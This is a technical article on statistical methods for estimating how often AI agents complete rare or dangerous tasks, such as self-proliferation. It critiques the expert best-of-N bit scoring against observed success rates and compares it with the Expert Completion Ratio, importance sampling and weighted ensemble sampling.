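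Many other priors also sum to one. The obvious alternative is 2⁻ⁱ, which halves the probability at each position, so position i takes exactly i bits.

| Index | Prior 1/(i(i + 1)) | Charge in bits | Prior 2⁻ⁱ | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.58 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4.32 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/30 | 4.91 | 1/32 | 5 |
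| 8 | 1/72 | 6.17 | 1/256 | 8 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.09 | 1/65,536 | 16 |

The two priors differ little over the first five positions. They diverge further down because 2⁻ⁱ falls much faster, so choosing the last action in a list of 16 counts as twice as many bits of help under 2⁻ⁱ as under 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark and colleagues call 1/(i(i + 1)) a reasonable choice because it spreads the probability more evenly over the list and falls with i, so a less likely action counts as more help. It is a sensible convention, but nobody derived it from how often experts choose each position.

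The number of bits added for each action also matters for the instruction to take the first acceptable action. An expert who looked for the best action would often use more bits at a single step, but might need fewer steps. For example, an action in fifth place adds 4.91 bits. If it achieves as much as five ordinary actions, each first in its list, the totals are almost the same, because those five would add 5 bits. The two approaches would still produce quite different runs, so evaluators need to choose one before they start.

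### A worked run

In an invented example, an agent needs five steps to get a language model running on a rented server. The first two steps are checking the server's memory and creating a software environment, and the expert accepts the first action on the list both times. At the third step, the top two actions would install a version of a library that doesn't work with the server's graphics driver, so the expert takes the third. At the fourth step, downloading the model, the expert accepts the first action again. At the fifth, most of the proposals would start the model with settings that exceed the available memory, and the first workable one is eighth on the list.

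| Step | Index | Charge in bits | Running total | Running probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.58 | 5.58 | 1/48 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.58 | 1/96 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.17 | 12.75 | 1/6,912 |

The total is about 12.8 bits. To convert bits into a probability, the evaluator raises 2 to the power of minus the total, which gives 1 in 6,912. The same figure comes from multiplying the prior probabilities directly:

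1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/72 = 1/6,912.

Nearly half of the bits come from the last step, so the evaluator can see that the agent is weakest there. With 2⁻ⁱ as the prior, the same run would take 14 bits, or a chance of 1 in 16,384.

Strictly, 1 in 6,912 is the chance that someone picking positions at random from the prior would make the same five choices as the expert. The model's own probabilities affect this figure only through the order of the list, so it can be very far from the agent's real chance of success.

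If the run covered only one of several milestones, the estimate for the whole task is the run's result multiplied by the agent's pass rates on the other milestones. For example, if the agent passes the other two milestones in 50% and 30% of runs, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 1/6,912, or about 1 in 46,000.

Evaluators can also report the bits of expert intervention without converting them. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), Google's report on a family of open models, does this to show how much help a model needed with each challenge.

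Rounding can change the reported result. The documentation from UK Government BEIS gives the charge as log₂⌈i(i + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Since i(i + 1) is already whole, the brackets have no effect. If they were around the logarithm instead, they would round each charge up to a whole bit, and the worked run would total 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 7 = 14 bits instead of 12.8. The formula that Højmark and colleagues give has no rounding. Anyone who restores the old software should check whether it rounds the logarithm, because doing so can add most of a bit at every step where the index is above 1.

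The second is averaging. Suppose two guided runs take 10 and 16 bits of help. Their average is 13 bits, which converts to a probability of 1 in 8,192, but converting each run first and then averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 2,000. Højmark and colleagues averaged the estimates from three runs and left out any that failed, because a probability of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. In the five-step example with 5% acceptable actions, this rule would discard about 94% of guided runs, so the average should be reported with the share of runs that were completed.

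### Practical limits

The main drawback is how much of the expert's time a run takes. With 16 actions per step and a limit of 30 messages, as in the test by Højmark and colleagues, one run can put 480 candidate actions in front of the expert. The expert can read far fewer by stopping at the first acceptable action in each list, as in the worked run, where the expert reads 14 of the 80. At one minute per action, a 30-step run takes between half an hour and eight hours. A thousand-step run would take about 17 hours even if the agent's first proposal were always acceptable. Unguided runs can continue overnight and in parallel if the evaluator allows automatic approval, but a guided run has to pause whenever the expert is unavailable.

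The expert must also be good enough at the task to recognise an unusual approach that would work. Someone who knows only the standard solution will reject other valid actions, and the agent will seem to need more help than it does. Few people have the skill for the most dangerous tasks, and the evaluator may have to rely on one of them.

A single disagreement between experts can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose one expert accepts the first action and another considers it a dead end and takes the sixth. The first choice counts as 1 bit and the second as 5.39, so this one step makes their estimates differ by a factor of 21. The transcripts also differ from then on, so comparing the experts' later choices no longer shows whether they agree. An easy way to check agreement is to save the lists from one run and have a second expert mark the first acceptable action in each. Højmark and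 colleagues report no such comparison.

Finally, the software needs the actions' probabilities to sort them. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can always compute these. When a model is available only through a company's interface, the company has to return the probability of each sampled token, and many providers don't. Without those probabilities, the expert can still choose among 16 actions, but the index no longer shows how the chosen action ranks by probability.

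Ranking actions by probability is even harder with models that reason at length in private before acting, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the probability covers the reasoning, the ranking depends largely on the reasoning's length. At an average probability of 0.8 per token, an action that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning gets a probability more than 10¹⁹ times that of an action that follows 1,200, whatever the two commands are. If the probability covers only the visible command, it may be close to one for all 16 actions, because the reasoning has already determined each command.

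An evaluator without usable probabilities could rank the actions by how often each appears among the 16 samples. This works for short commands, which tend to repeat, but 16 attempts at a page of code will probably all be different. The evaluator could also present the samples in random order, without removing duplicates. The index then shows how many samples the expert had to read to find an acceptable one, which depends directly on how often the model produces acceptable samples.

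## Why expert bits are not a success probability

2^(−bits) is always between 0 and 1, but that alone doesn't make it an estimate of the agent's success rate. The expert makes success far more common in guided runs than when the agent works alone, so the evaluator has to correct for the difference. Højmark and colleagues point out that importance sampling is a standard statistical method for doing this, and that expert best-of-N uses a different correction.

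### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often something happens under one process by drawing samples from another process in which it happens more often. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent alone produces attempt x, and g(x) the probability that the sampling process produces it. Each sampled attempt then counts with an importance weight of

w(x) = f(x) / g(x).

The evaluator multiplies each result (1 for success, 0 for failure) by its weight and takes the average. This gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's own success rate if the sampling process can produce every successful attempt that the agent can.

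For example, suppose an agent takes approach A in 98% of its runs and approach B in 2%. Approach A never works and approach B works half the time, so the agent succeeds 1% of the time. The evaluator now changes the prompt so that the agent takes each approach equally often, without affecting how well either works. In 100 runs, about 50 use approach B and 25 succeed. Each success has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimate is

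25 × 0.04 / 100 = 0.01,

which is correct. It is also much more precise than the end-to-end estimate. With 100 ordinary runs, the standard error would be about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself. With 100 weighted runs, it is 0.17 points.

The precision doesn't help if the weights are wrong. An evaluator who used a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.04 would get 0.5% on average, and more runs would only bring the estimate closer to 0.5%.

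Correct weights can still give poor estimates if the sampling process rarely takes some of the routes to success. Suppose approach A works 1% of the time after all, which raises the agent's true success rate to 1.98%, and the new prompt steers 99% of runs to approach B. Only one run in 10,000 now succeeds through approach A, and that success has a weight of 0.98/0.01 = 98. In batches of 100 runs, about 99% of the batches contain no such success and give an estimate near 1%. Most of the others give an estimate near 99%. The average over many batches is right, but a single batch will usually give an estimate of about half the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, and looks for a sampling process that makes all routes to a rare event more likely by similar factors.

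Importance sampling works well on language models when coverage is good. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to each query in the StrongREJECT benchmark. For most queries, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same rate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and also found that importance sampling beat ordinary sampling.

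### The right weight for one step

In expert best-of-N, the agent and the expert together form the sampling process. Let q be the share of the model's actions that are acceptable at some step. The simplest expert to analyse picks among the acceptable actions in proportion to how often the model proposes them. If q is 0.25, an acceptable action that the model proposes 5% of the time makes up 20% of this expert's choices, so its weight is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. For every acceptable action x, g(x) = f(x)/q, so the weight is always q.

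If a quarter of the model's actions at a step are acceptable, the agent alone passes that step a quarter of the time. Multiplying these probabilities across all steps gives the chance of completing the task, as long as any unacceptable action ends the run. If the agent can recover from some of its mistakes, the true success rate is higher. Over ten steps with q = 0.9, an agent that never recovers succeeds 35% of the time, and one that repairs half of its mistakes succeeds 60% of the time.

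Expert best-of-N uses a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)) per step in place of q, where i is the position of the chosen action in the sorted list. Højmark and colleagues point out that this factor is at most 1/2, even at a step where almost every action the model proposes would make progress and the factor should be close to 1.

A guided run of k steps therefore can't give an estimate above 2⁻ᵏ. For a run that uses all 30 messages Højmark and colleagues allowed, the estimate is at most about one in a billion, even if the agent always succeeds. The estimate also depends on how the agent divides up its work. Five routine commands add 5 bits if the agent sends them as separate messages but 1 bit if it sends them as a single script, so the estimates for two agents that may be equally reliable can differ by a factor of 16.

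### How large the error is on average

The size of the error at each step follows from q if two simplifying assumptions hold: the order of the list is unrelated to whether an action is acceptable, and the list is long. The first acceptable action is then in position i with probability q(1 − q)^(i − 1), because the i − 1 actions above it must all be unacceptable. The average factor is

q × [1/2 + (1 − q)/6 + (1 − q)²/12 + …].

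To add up this series, split each 1/(i(i + 1)) into 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and use the standard series for the logarithm, in which r + r²/2 + r³/3 + … equals −ln(1 − r). With r = 1 − q, the result is

average factor = q(1 − q + q ln q) / (1 − q)².

The table compares this with the correct weight. The last column assumes ten steps of equal difficulty whose positions are independent.

| Acceptable share q (the correct weight) | Average factor used | Underestimate at one step | Underestimate over ten steps |
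|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 2.0 times | 990 times |
| 0.9 | 0.466 | 1.9 times | 730 times |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.6 times | 130 times |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 1.2 times | 6.7 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0096 | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |

The error is close to a factor of two at easy steps and almost disappears at hard ones. How far the estimate falls therefore depends mostly on the number of easy steps, where the agent needs no help.

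The cause is that the formula counts only one of the actions that would have worked. Imagine someone who picks positions at random from the prior. If every action on the list is acceptable, this person always makes progress. But the expert stops at the first position, so the evaluator counts only the 1/2 that belongs to it and ignores the 1/2 that belongs to all the others. (The golden-solution estimate is too low for a similar reason, since it covers one way of completing the task.)

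If the expert instead marked every acceptable position and the evaluator added up their prior probabilities, the average total would be exactly q, because each position is acceptable with probability q and the prior sums to one. A hard step seldom has a second acceptable action near the top of the list, so stopping at the first one leaves out little of that total.

Real lists are not in random order, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose 15 of the 16 samples are the same bad command and one is a good command. After the software removes duplicates, the good command is second of two, and its factor is 1/6. The correct weight is probably nearer 1/16, so the estimate for this step is too high. Now suppose all 16 samples are different, and eight are useless short commands while the other eight are working scripts. Sorting by joint probability tends to put the short commands first,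 so the first script may be ninth, with a factor of 1/90. Half of the model's actions are acceptable, so the estimate for this step is 45 times too low.

### Hard steps and failed runs

The average error at hard steps is small, but the average depends on a few unusual runs. At q = 0.01, more than half of the average factor comes from the one run in 100 in which the first action on the list is acceptable. The median position of the first acceptable action is 69, which gives a factor of about 1 in 4,800, or 48 times less than the correct weight. An evaluator would need hundreds of runs to get close to the average, but Højmark and colleagues made three per task.

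A list of 16 actions is also too short for such steps. At q = 0.01, the list contains no acceptable action 85% of the time, and the guided run then fails. Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of their averages because each would have counted as an infinite number of bits. An average of probabilities can include failed runs as zeros, and leaving them out raises the estimate.

The effect can be larger than the original bias. In the earlier five-step example, 5% of the model's actions are acceptable at each step. The agent succeeds alone about 3.1 times in 10 million, and about 5.5% of guided runs reach the end. The estimates below use lists of 16 in random order.

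| Estimate | Value | Compared with the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs, failures counted as zero | 1.6 in 10 million | half |
| Average over completed runs only | 29 in 10 million | 9 times too high |
| One completed run with the average number of bits (26.7) | 0.09 in 10 million | 33 times too low |

So on a hard task, the same procedure may greatly underestimate or overestimate the probability of success, depending on how many runs the evaluator makes and how they treat the failures. It is safe to say that expert best-of-N underestimates success on tasks with many easy steps, but on hard tasks a few guided runs give almost no information about the order of magnitude of that probability.

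### Whether another formula could work

Two to the power of minus the bits is the wrong conversion to a success probability, and Højmark and colleagues argue in an appendix that no general conversion exists. If they are right, an evaluator could not find one by fitting a curve to bits and observed success rates from many tasks.

No function can convert expert bits to a success rate, because two tasks can take the same number of bits and have very different success rates. Suppose an easy task takes few bits and a hard task takes many. The evaluator can add trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world" to the console, until both tasks take the same number of bits. Each step adds a bit, because choosing even the first action on the list takes a bit, but the agent practically never fails it, so the easy task still has a much higher success rate.

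Suppose the easy task takes two steps and 2 bits, and the agent completes it 95% of the time. The hard task takes five steps and 12.75 bits, and the agent completes it one time in 5,000. Adding eleven trivial steps to the easy task brings it to 13 bits. If the agent passes each of them 99.9% of the time, it still completes the longer task 94% of the time. The two totals don't match exactly because most positions add a fractional number of bits, but the easy task now has slightly more bits than the hard one and a success rate thousands of times higher. A curve calibrated to convert bits into success probability would therefore have to rise steeply as the agent needed more help.

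The argument is sound, but it shows only that the total number of bits isn't enough to determine the probability of success. A formula that also used the number of steps could tell these two tasks apart, because one took 13 bits over 13 steps and the other took 12.75 bits over five steps.

The simplest such formula subtracts one bit per step, which changes the factor from 1/(i(i + 1)) to 2/(i(i + 1)). Accepting the first action then adds 0 bits, accepting the second adds 1.58, and accepting the eighth adds 5.17. Trivial steps no longer affect the estimate, and neither does how an agent splits routine work into messages.

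But the correction doubles the factor at every step, including the hard ones, where it was already nearly right on average. Under the same assumptions as before, the estimate is now too high:

| Acceptable share q | Average factor after subtracting a bit | Overestimate at one step | Overestimate over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.2 times | 7.8 times |
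| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 times | 150 times |
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 times | 700 times |

The new factors also sum to two over an infinite list, so they aren't probabilities. The adjusted bits therefore lose their meaning in information theory as the length of a message from the expert to the agent.

Højmark and colleagues say that a different prior might help slightly but would not fix the problem. With a prior that gives the first position a probability of 0.99, a trivial step adds only 0.015 bits, and twenty of them add 0.3 bits. But the remaining 0.01 is split among all the other positions, so any other choice adds at least 6.6 bits. If the expert takes the second action at a step where half of the model's actions were acceptable, the estimated success probability falls by a factor of 100 or more.

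A stronger argument against all such repairs is that even the complete list of positions doesn't determine the agent's success rate. Two twenty-step tasks show this. In the first, 99.9% of the model's actions are acceptable at every step. In the second, half of the samples at every step are the same correct command, and the other half are mistakes, all different. The correct command is the model's most probable action, so it is listed first. In almost every guided run of either task, the expert takes the first action at all twenty steps.

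Both tasks have the same record of 20 bits over 20 steps, with every position equal to 1. But the agent alone completes the first task 98% of the time and the second about one time in a million. The original formula gives one in a million for both, and subtracting a bit per step gives 100% for both. Any other formula based on the positions would also give the two tasks the same estimate.

The record does not include the share of samples that were acceptable. In the second task, about eight of the 16 samples at each step are copies of the correct command, but the software merges them into one line before the expert sees the list. An evaluator who wants to know q has to count the acceptable samples, as is done in the Expert Completion Ratio, a variant of the procedure.

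### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared the original formula with observed success rates on the ten tasks they had used for milestones, with three guided runs of each. The paper reports 16 sampled actions per step, whereas an earlier account of the same experiment reports 10, with identical estimates. The discrepancy hardly matters for tasks in which the expert seldom had to read far down the list.

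The observed rates below come from 100 unaided runs per task, counting any run with the right final answer as a success.

| Task | Observed unaided success | Expert best-of-N estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 4 times |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | at least 500 times |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 17 times |
| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 8 times |
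| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% | 28 times |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 6 times |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 200 times |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 450 times |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 17 times |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 240 times |

All ten estimates are too low, by a geometric mean factor of about 40. This counts marathon pace, whose estimate rounds to zero, as a factor of 500. These errors are much larger than the noise in the observed rates, which is at most about ten percentage points either way.

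The "Double then double" task shows the effect of the fixed one bit per step almost in isolation. The agent submits the number 1, then keeps doubling it and submitting the result until it has made eight submissions. GPT-3.5 does this correctly 96% of the time, so the expert would have had nothing to correct. Accepting the agent's first choice eight times still adds up to 8 bits, which implies a success probability of 2⁻⁸, or 0.0039 (reported as 0.004). Subtracting one bit per step would have given 100%, which is much closer to the actual 96%.

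Freon volume, in which GPT-4o works out quantities of the gas under various conditions, is probably a similar case. The estimated success probability of 0.002 is what nine first choices would give, since 2⁻⁹ is 0.00195. Højmark and colleagues report only averages, not the position of each choice, so a shorter run with one or two lower choices is also possible. But GPT-4o succeeds alone 91% of the time, so it can't have needed much help. If nine steps all had to go right, about 99% of its options at each step would have been acceptable.

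The Collatz sequence task has the highest estimate, an average of 13.8%. Three first choices already bring the estimate down to 12.5%, so at least one of its runs must have finished in one or two messages. Several differences between tasks in the table may therefore reflect run length more than task difficulty.

The estimates don't even put the tasks in the right order. The agent nearly always fails at agent script and nearly always succeeds at freon volume, yet the estimate for agent script is four times as high. The rank correlation between the observed rates and the estimates is about 0.06 (0.07 with the common shortcut formula that ignores ties), where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. But with only ten tasks, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so there could still be a moderate relationship.

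Underestimating an agent's chance of success is dangerous in a safety evaluation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause a false alarm or waste auditing effort. If freon volume had been a dangerous task, an evaluator who relied on the guided runs would have reported a 1 in 500 chance for something the agent does nine times out of ten.

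### What the test leaves open

The result is weaker evidence about the method's intended use, in which Phuong and colleagues turn to the expert only after unaided runs have failed. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more, so they would almost never have reached the expert. If an evaluator had first made ten unaided runs of each, there would have been only about a 9% chance that at least one of the nine produced no successes.

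For those nine tasks, the formula's arithmetic also largely determined the outcome in advance. A guided run of three or more steps can't give an estimate above 12.5%, so the estimate for any task with a true rate of 25% had to be too low unless the agent finished in one or two messages. The test confirms that the formula fails on tasks made up mostly of easy steps, and shows by how much.

Guiding the agent through whole tasks also made the errors larger than in the original sequence of methods. Phuong and colleagues use the expert only for milestones that the agent never passes. They estimate the others from ordinary pass rates, which don't add a fixed number of bits per step. This reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them, because a failed milestone can still contain many easy steps, such as listing files or reading documentation.

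The expert estimate came closest on agent script, the one task with rare successes, where it was 0.8% and the observed rate was 3%. The observed rate comes from three successes in 100 runs, and its 95% interval of 0.6% to 8.5% includes the estimate. Agent script was also the only one of the ten tasks where the expert method did better than the milestone method, which estimated 0.1%. The smaller error on this task fits the calculation that the bias shrinks as steps get harder, but a single task with at most three guided runs can't confirm it. Højmark and colleagues don't say how many guided runs failed, so it is unclear how much leaving those runs out raised the estimates.

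The choice of tasks was practical, because checking an indirect method requires a known success rate. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to any useful precision takes tens of thousands of runs, so an indirect method takes the most runs to test on the tasks where it is most needed.

Phuong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Højmark and colleagues thank Phuong for clarifying the procedure, so they probably understood it correctly when they tested it. In the abstract of their last revision, from October 2024, they still blame "an inherently flawed re-weighting factor" for the underestimates. Nobody seems to have tested expert bits against observed success rates since then, either on newer models or on rarer successes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite both papers, but they reanalyse only the milestone results and describe the expert's part as help scores in bits.

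Google also used the bits as a score in *Gemma 2*, which reports each model's total over ten self-proliferation tasks. Converting these totals into probabilities would be absurd, since even the lowest would mean a 1 in 10³³²⁵ chance of completing all ten tasks.

| Model | Milestones passed, of 45 | Expert bits for all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 12,462 |
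| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16 | 13,026 |

The models that passed more milestones also needed fewer bits, which is some evidence that the score can rank models on a fixed set of tasks. But three models is a small sample, and the fixed one bit per message complicates even this use. Gemma 2 27B needed 564 fewer bits than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If Ultra took 564 more messages over the ten tasks, about 56 per task, that alone would explain the gap, even if the expert accepted Ultra's first proposal every time.

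## Estimators that weight the expert's judgement correctly

An expert can estimate the correct weight for a step by counting all the acceptable samples instead of stopping at the first. Højmark and colleagues built the Expert Completion Ratio on this idea.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

At each step, the software samples N actions from the same transcript and keeps the duplicates, so a command that appears six times counts six times. The expert reads all N, counts the k that would make progress, and picks the best of them. The software carries out that action, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or fails. The basic estimate for the whole task is the product of the ratios over all s steps:

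estimate = (k₁/N) × (k₂/N) × … × (kₛ/N).

If the five steps of a run have 10, 10, 4, 9 and 2 acceptable samples out of ten, the estimate is 1 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 7.2%. The two routine steps don't lower this estimate, whereas expert best-of-N would have halved its estimate at each of them.

Højmark and colleagues used a Bayesian version of each ratio, as in the milestone method. Their prior in effect adds 0.02 to both the acceptable and unacceptable counts. Ten acceptable samples out of ten therefore give 10.02/10.04, or 99.8%, which leaves a small chance of failure at steps where every sample looked acceptable.

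This also helps to settle whether they used 10 or 16 samples per step, since their two accounts of the experiment differ. "Double then double" takes eight steps. If all ten samples were acceptable at every step, the estimate would be (10.02/10.04)⁸, or 98.4%, which is exactly what they report. If all 16 were acceptable, it would be 99.0%, so they probably used ten.

### Results on the ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues made three guided runs per task and counted unfinished runs as zero, whereas expert best-of-N had left them out. The table compares the average estimates with success rates from 100 unaided runs under both kinds of grading.

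| Task | Unaided success, final answer only | Unaided success, every milestone in order | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 20% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 27% | 36.6% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 30% | 29.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 38% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 64.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 36.7% |
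| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 23.9% |
| Food sales | 95% | 73% | 69.6% |
| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 98.4% |

Eight of the ten estimates are below the rate for final answers, but across all ten tasks they are too low by a geometric mean factor of only 1.7, compared with about 40 for expert best-of-N. They also put the tasks in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.06 for expert best-of-N. With only ten tasks, the 95% interval for the 0.77 is wide, at roughly 0.3 to 0.9, but it is entirely above zero, so the estimates do provide information about difficulty.

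The milestone method still did better on the same tasks. Its estimates differed from the final-answer rates by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the Expert Completion Ratio, and their rank correlation with those rates was 0.95. However, it used 100 trials of every milestone, and it needs tasks that someone has already divided into stages.

The Expert Completion Ratio fits the stricter grading much better, with an average error of 8 points. One likely reason is that an expert who knows the intended solution tends to reject proposals that depart from it. The results for Food sales fit this explanation. The estimate of 69.6% is close to the 73% of runs in which the agent passed every milestone in order, but the agent reached the right answer in 95% of runs.

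### Rejected actions and favoured branches

Højmark and colleagues name two questionable assumptions in their method. Under one of them, if the expert accepts three samples out of ten, the product counts the other seven as certain failures. This pushes the estimate down, because an agent that notices its mistakes can recover from some of them.

Freon volume shows roughly how large the effect is. If its runs took nine steps, as their expert best-of-N estimate suggests, and all finished, an estimate of 23.9% means the expert rejected about 15% of samples at a typical step. An agent that succeeds 91% of the time can lose only about 1% of its runs per step, so on these figures it would have recovered from more than nine in ten of the actions the expert rejected.

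The method also assumes that all acceptable actions lead to equally good positions, even though the expert continues from the best one. Suppose that all of the model's first actions are acceptable, but a tenth of them lead to a position with a 90% chance of success and the rest to one with a 10% chance. The true success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. With ten samples, the expert finds at least one of the better actions 65% of the time, so the estimate averages 62%.

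The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so an accurate estimate may only mean that they happened to cancel. On these tasks, the rejected actions evidently mattered more. The opposite could easily be true on tasks where success depends on one unusually good idea, because the expert will pick that idea whenever it appears.

### A version that is provably unbiased

The second error disappears if the software continues from an acceptable action chosen at random. Højmark and colleagues don't analyse this version, but a short proof shows what it estimates.

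Let V(s) be the chance that the agent, starting from state s, completes the task using only acceptable actions. The state includes the transcript, the files, the remaining budget and anything else that affects what happens next. Once the task is over, V is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the estimate is correct by definition. Now suppose the procedure's estimate is correct on average for every state with fewer steps left than s.

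1. At state s, the software samples N actions and the expert accepts k of them. Let Vⱼ be the chance of finishing acceptably after action j.
2. The software picks each acceptable action with probability 1/k and multiplies the estimate for the rest of the run by k/N. Averaged over the pick, the result is (k/N) × (1/k) × ΣVⱼ = (1/N) × ΣVⱼ, where the sum covers the acceptable actions.
3. The k has cancelled. What remains is an average over N independent samples, in which acceptable actions count as Vⱼ and unacceptable ones as 0. Over many repetitions this averages V(s), because V(s) is the chance that the agent's own next action is acceptable and the run then finishes acceptably.

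So the procedure is also right on average at s, and we can show the same for the start by working backwards from the end of the task. If k is 0, the run ends and counts as zero. The proof holds only if the evaluator includes those zeros and the expert judges each sample by the same standard, whatever else is on the list.

V leaves out every success that includes an unacceptable action, so it can't exceed the true success probability p. The average estimate is therefore a lower bound on p. A single estimate may exceed p, but because the estimates are never negative and average at most p, the chance that one reaches 20p is at most 5%. So an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This bound is loose, but it holds however much the estimates vary.

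The proof doesn't require the expert to be right. An expert who accepts only the textbook solution still produces a valid bound, though it may be far below p. If the expert accepts everything, the ratio is 1 at every step and the procedure is the same as an ordinary unaided run. The most useful instruction to the expert is probably to reject an action only if the agent will almost certainly not recover from it.

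The same cancellation works when the choice isn't uniform. If the software picks sample j with probability πⱼ, it can multiply the estimate by 1/(N × πⱼ) instead of k/N, and the average is still correct. The expert can then favour the best action without biasing the result, as long as the software makes the final draw with known probabilities.

It even allows the evaluator to include the rejected actions. Suppose the expert accepts 4 of 16 samples, and the software picks one of those four 90% of the time and one of the other twelve 10% of the time. An accepted action then gets a factor of 0.28 and a rejected one 7.5. This procedure no longer excludes any route to success, so the estimate is unbiased for p itself, not only for V. However, the evaluator follows some bad actions to the end, and any success among them counts heavily, which increases the scatter.

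### How much of the expert's time this takes

Being right on average is of little use if single runs scatter widely. In the earlier five-step example, 5% of the model's actions are acceptable at each step and any other action ends the run. With s steps of equal difficulty and an acceptable share of q, the variance of one run's estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1 + (1 − q)/(qN))ˢ − 1.

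With 16 samples per step this comes to 49, so the standard deviation of a single run is seven times the true rate. Reducing the standard error to half the true rate takes about 200 guided runs. Many of them end early, but the expert still has to judge around 6,700 actions, which takes about 110 hours at a minute each. Unaided testing would need almost 13 million runs for the same precision.

Increasing the batch size is more efficient here than adding runs, because a larger batch is much less likely to contain no acceptable action and end the run. With 64 samples per step, about 11 runs are enough, and the expert judges about 3,200 actions.

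The expert has to judge every command in these lists, because the ratio depends on the whole count, but identical commands need only one judgement. The method doesn't require the model's token probabilities, so an evaluator can use it with models available only through a company's interface, provided that the interface allows repeated sampling from the same point.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

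A guided run follows one path and throws away the rest of each batch. Weighted ensemble sampling advances many partial runs side by side and moves effort towards the promising ones. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, and believe they are the first to do so.

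The evaluator starts N runs, gives each a weight of 1/N, and repeats four operations at a series of checkpoints.

1. **Extend.** The original, unmodified model continues every run to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. **Group.** A rule sorts the runs into groups that should have similar prospects.
3. **Copy or drop.** Each group gets a quota of places, usually the same for all groups. The software fills the places by drawing runs from the group at random, in proportion to their weights. It may draw one run several times and another not at all.
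4. **Reweight.** The software divides the group's total weight equally among its new members.

At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the runs that succeeded.

Suppose 16 agents have reached the first checkpoint, each with a weight of 1/16. Two have found a working approach and the other 14 seem stuck. If each group gets eight places, each run in the promising group has a weight of 1/64 and each run in the stuck group has a weight of 7/64. If four of the promising runs and one of the stuck runs then succeed, the estimate is 4/64 + 7/64, or about 17%.

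The estimate is unbiased however the runs are grouped, even at random. If a run has weight w in a group with total weight W and n places, the software makes n × w/W copies of it on average, each with weight W/n. The copies' total weight is therefore w on average, the same as the original run's. The extensions add no bias either, because the model itself generates them. The only requirements are that every occupied group keeps at least one place and that the grouping uses no information from later in the runs.

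If the choice among acceptable actions is random, the Expert Completion Ratio resembles a weighted ensemble with two groups, in which the acceptable group gets one place and the unacceptable group gets none. Because a whole group is dropped, the result is a lower bound rather than an unbiased estimate.

Grouping does affect the variance. Liu and colleagues show that in an ideal grouping, all runs in a group have the same chance of eventual success, and that the method beats direct sampling only if the grouping is close enough to this ideal.

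Their main experiment measured how often a small story-writing model, TinyStories-33M, produced a toxic story from an innocent opening. The rate for one opening was about 1.24 in 100,000. They made 40 estimates with each method, using 14,336 samples per estimate. The table's row for direct sampling is calculated from the binomial formula.

| Grouping of partial stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between repetitions | Estimates equal to zero | Gain over direct sampling |
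|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Model's internal state, later the toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 times |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 times |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 times |

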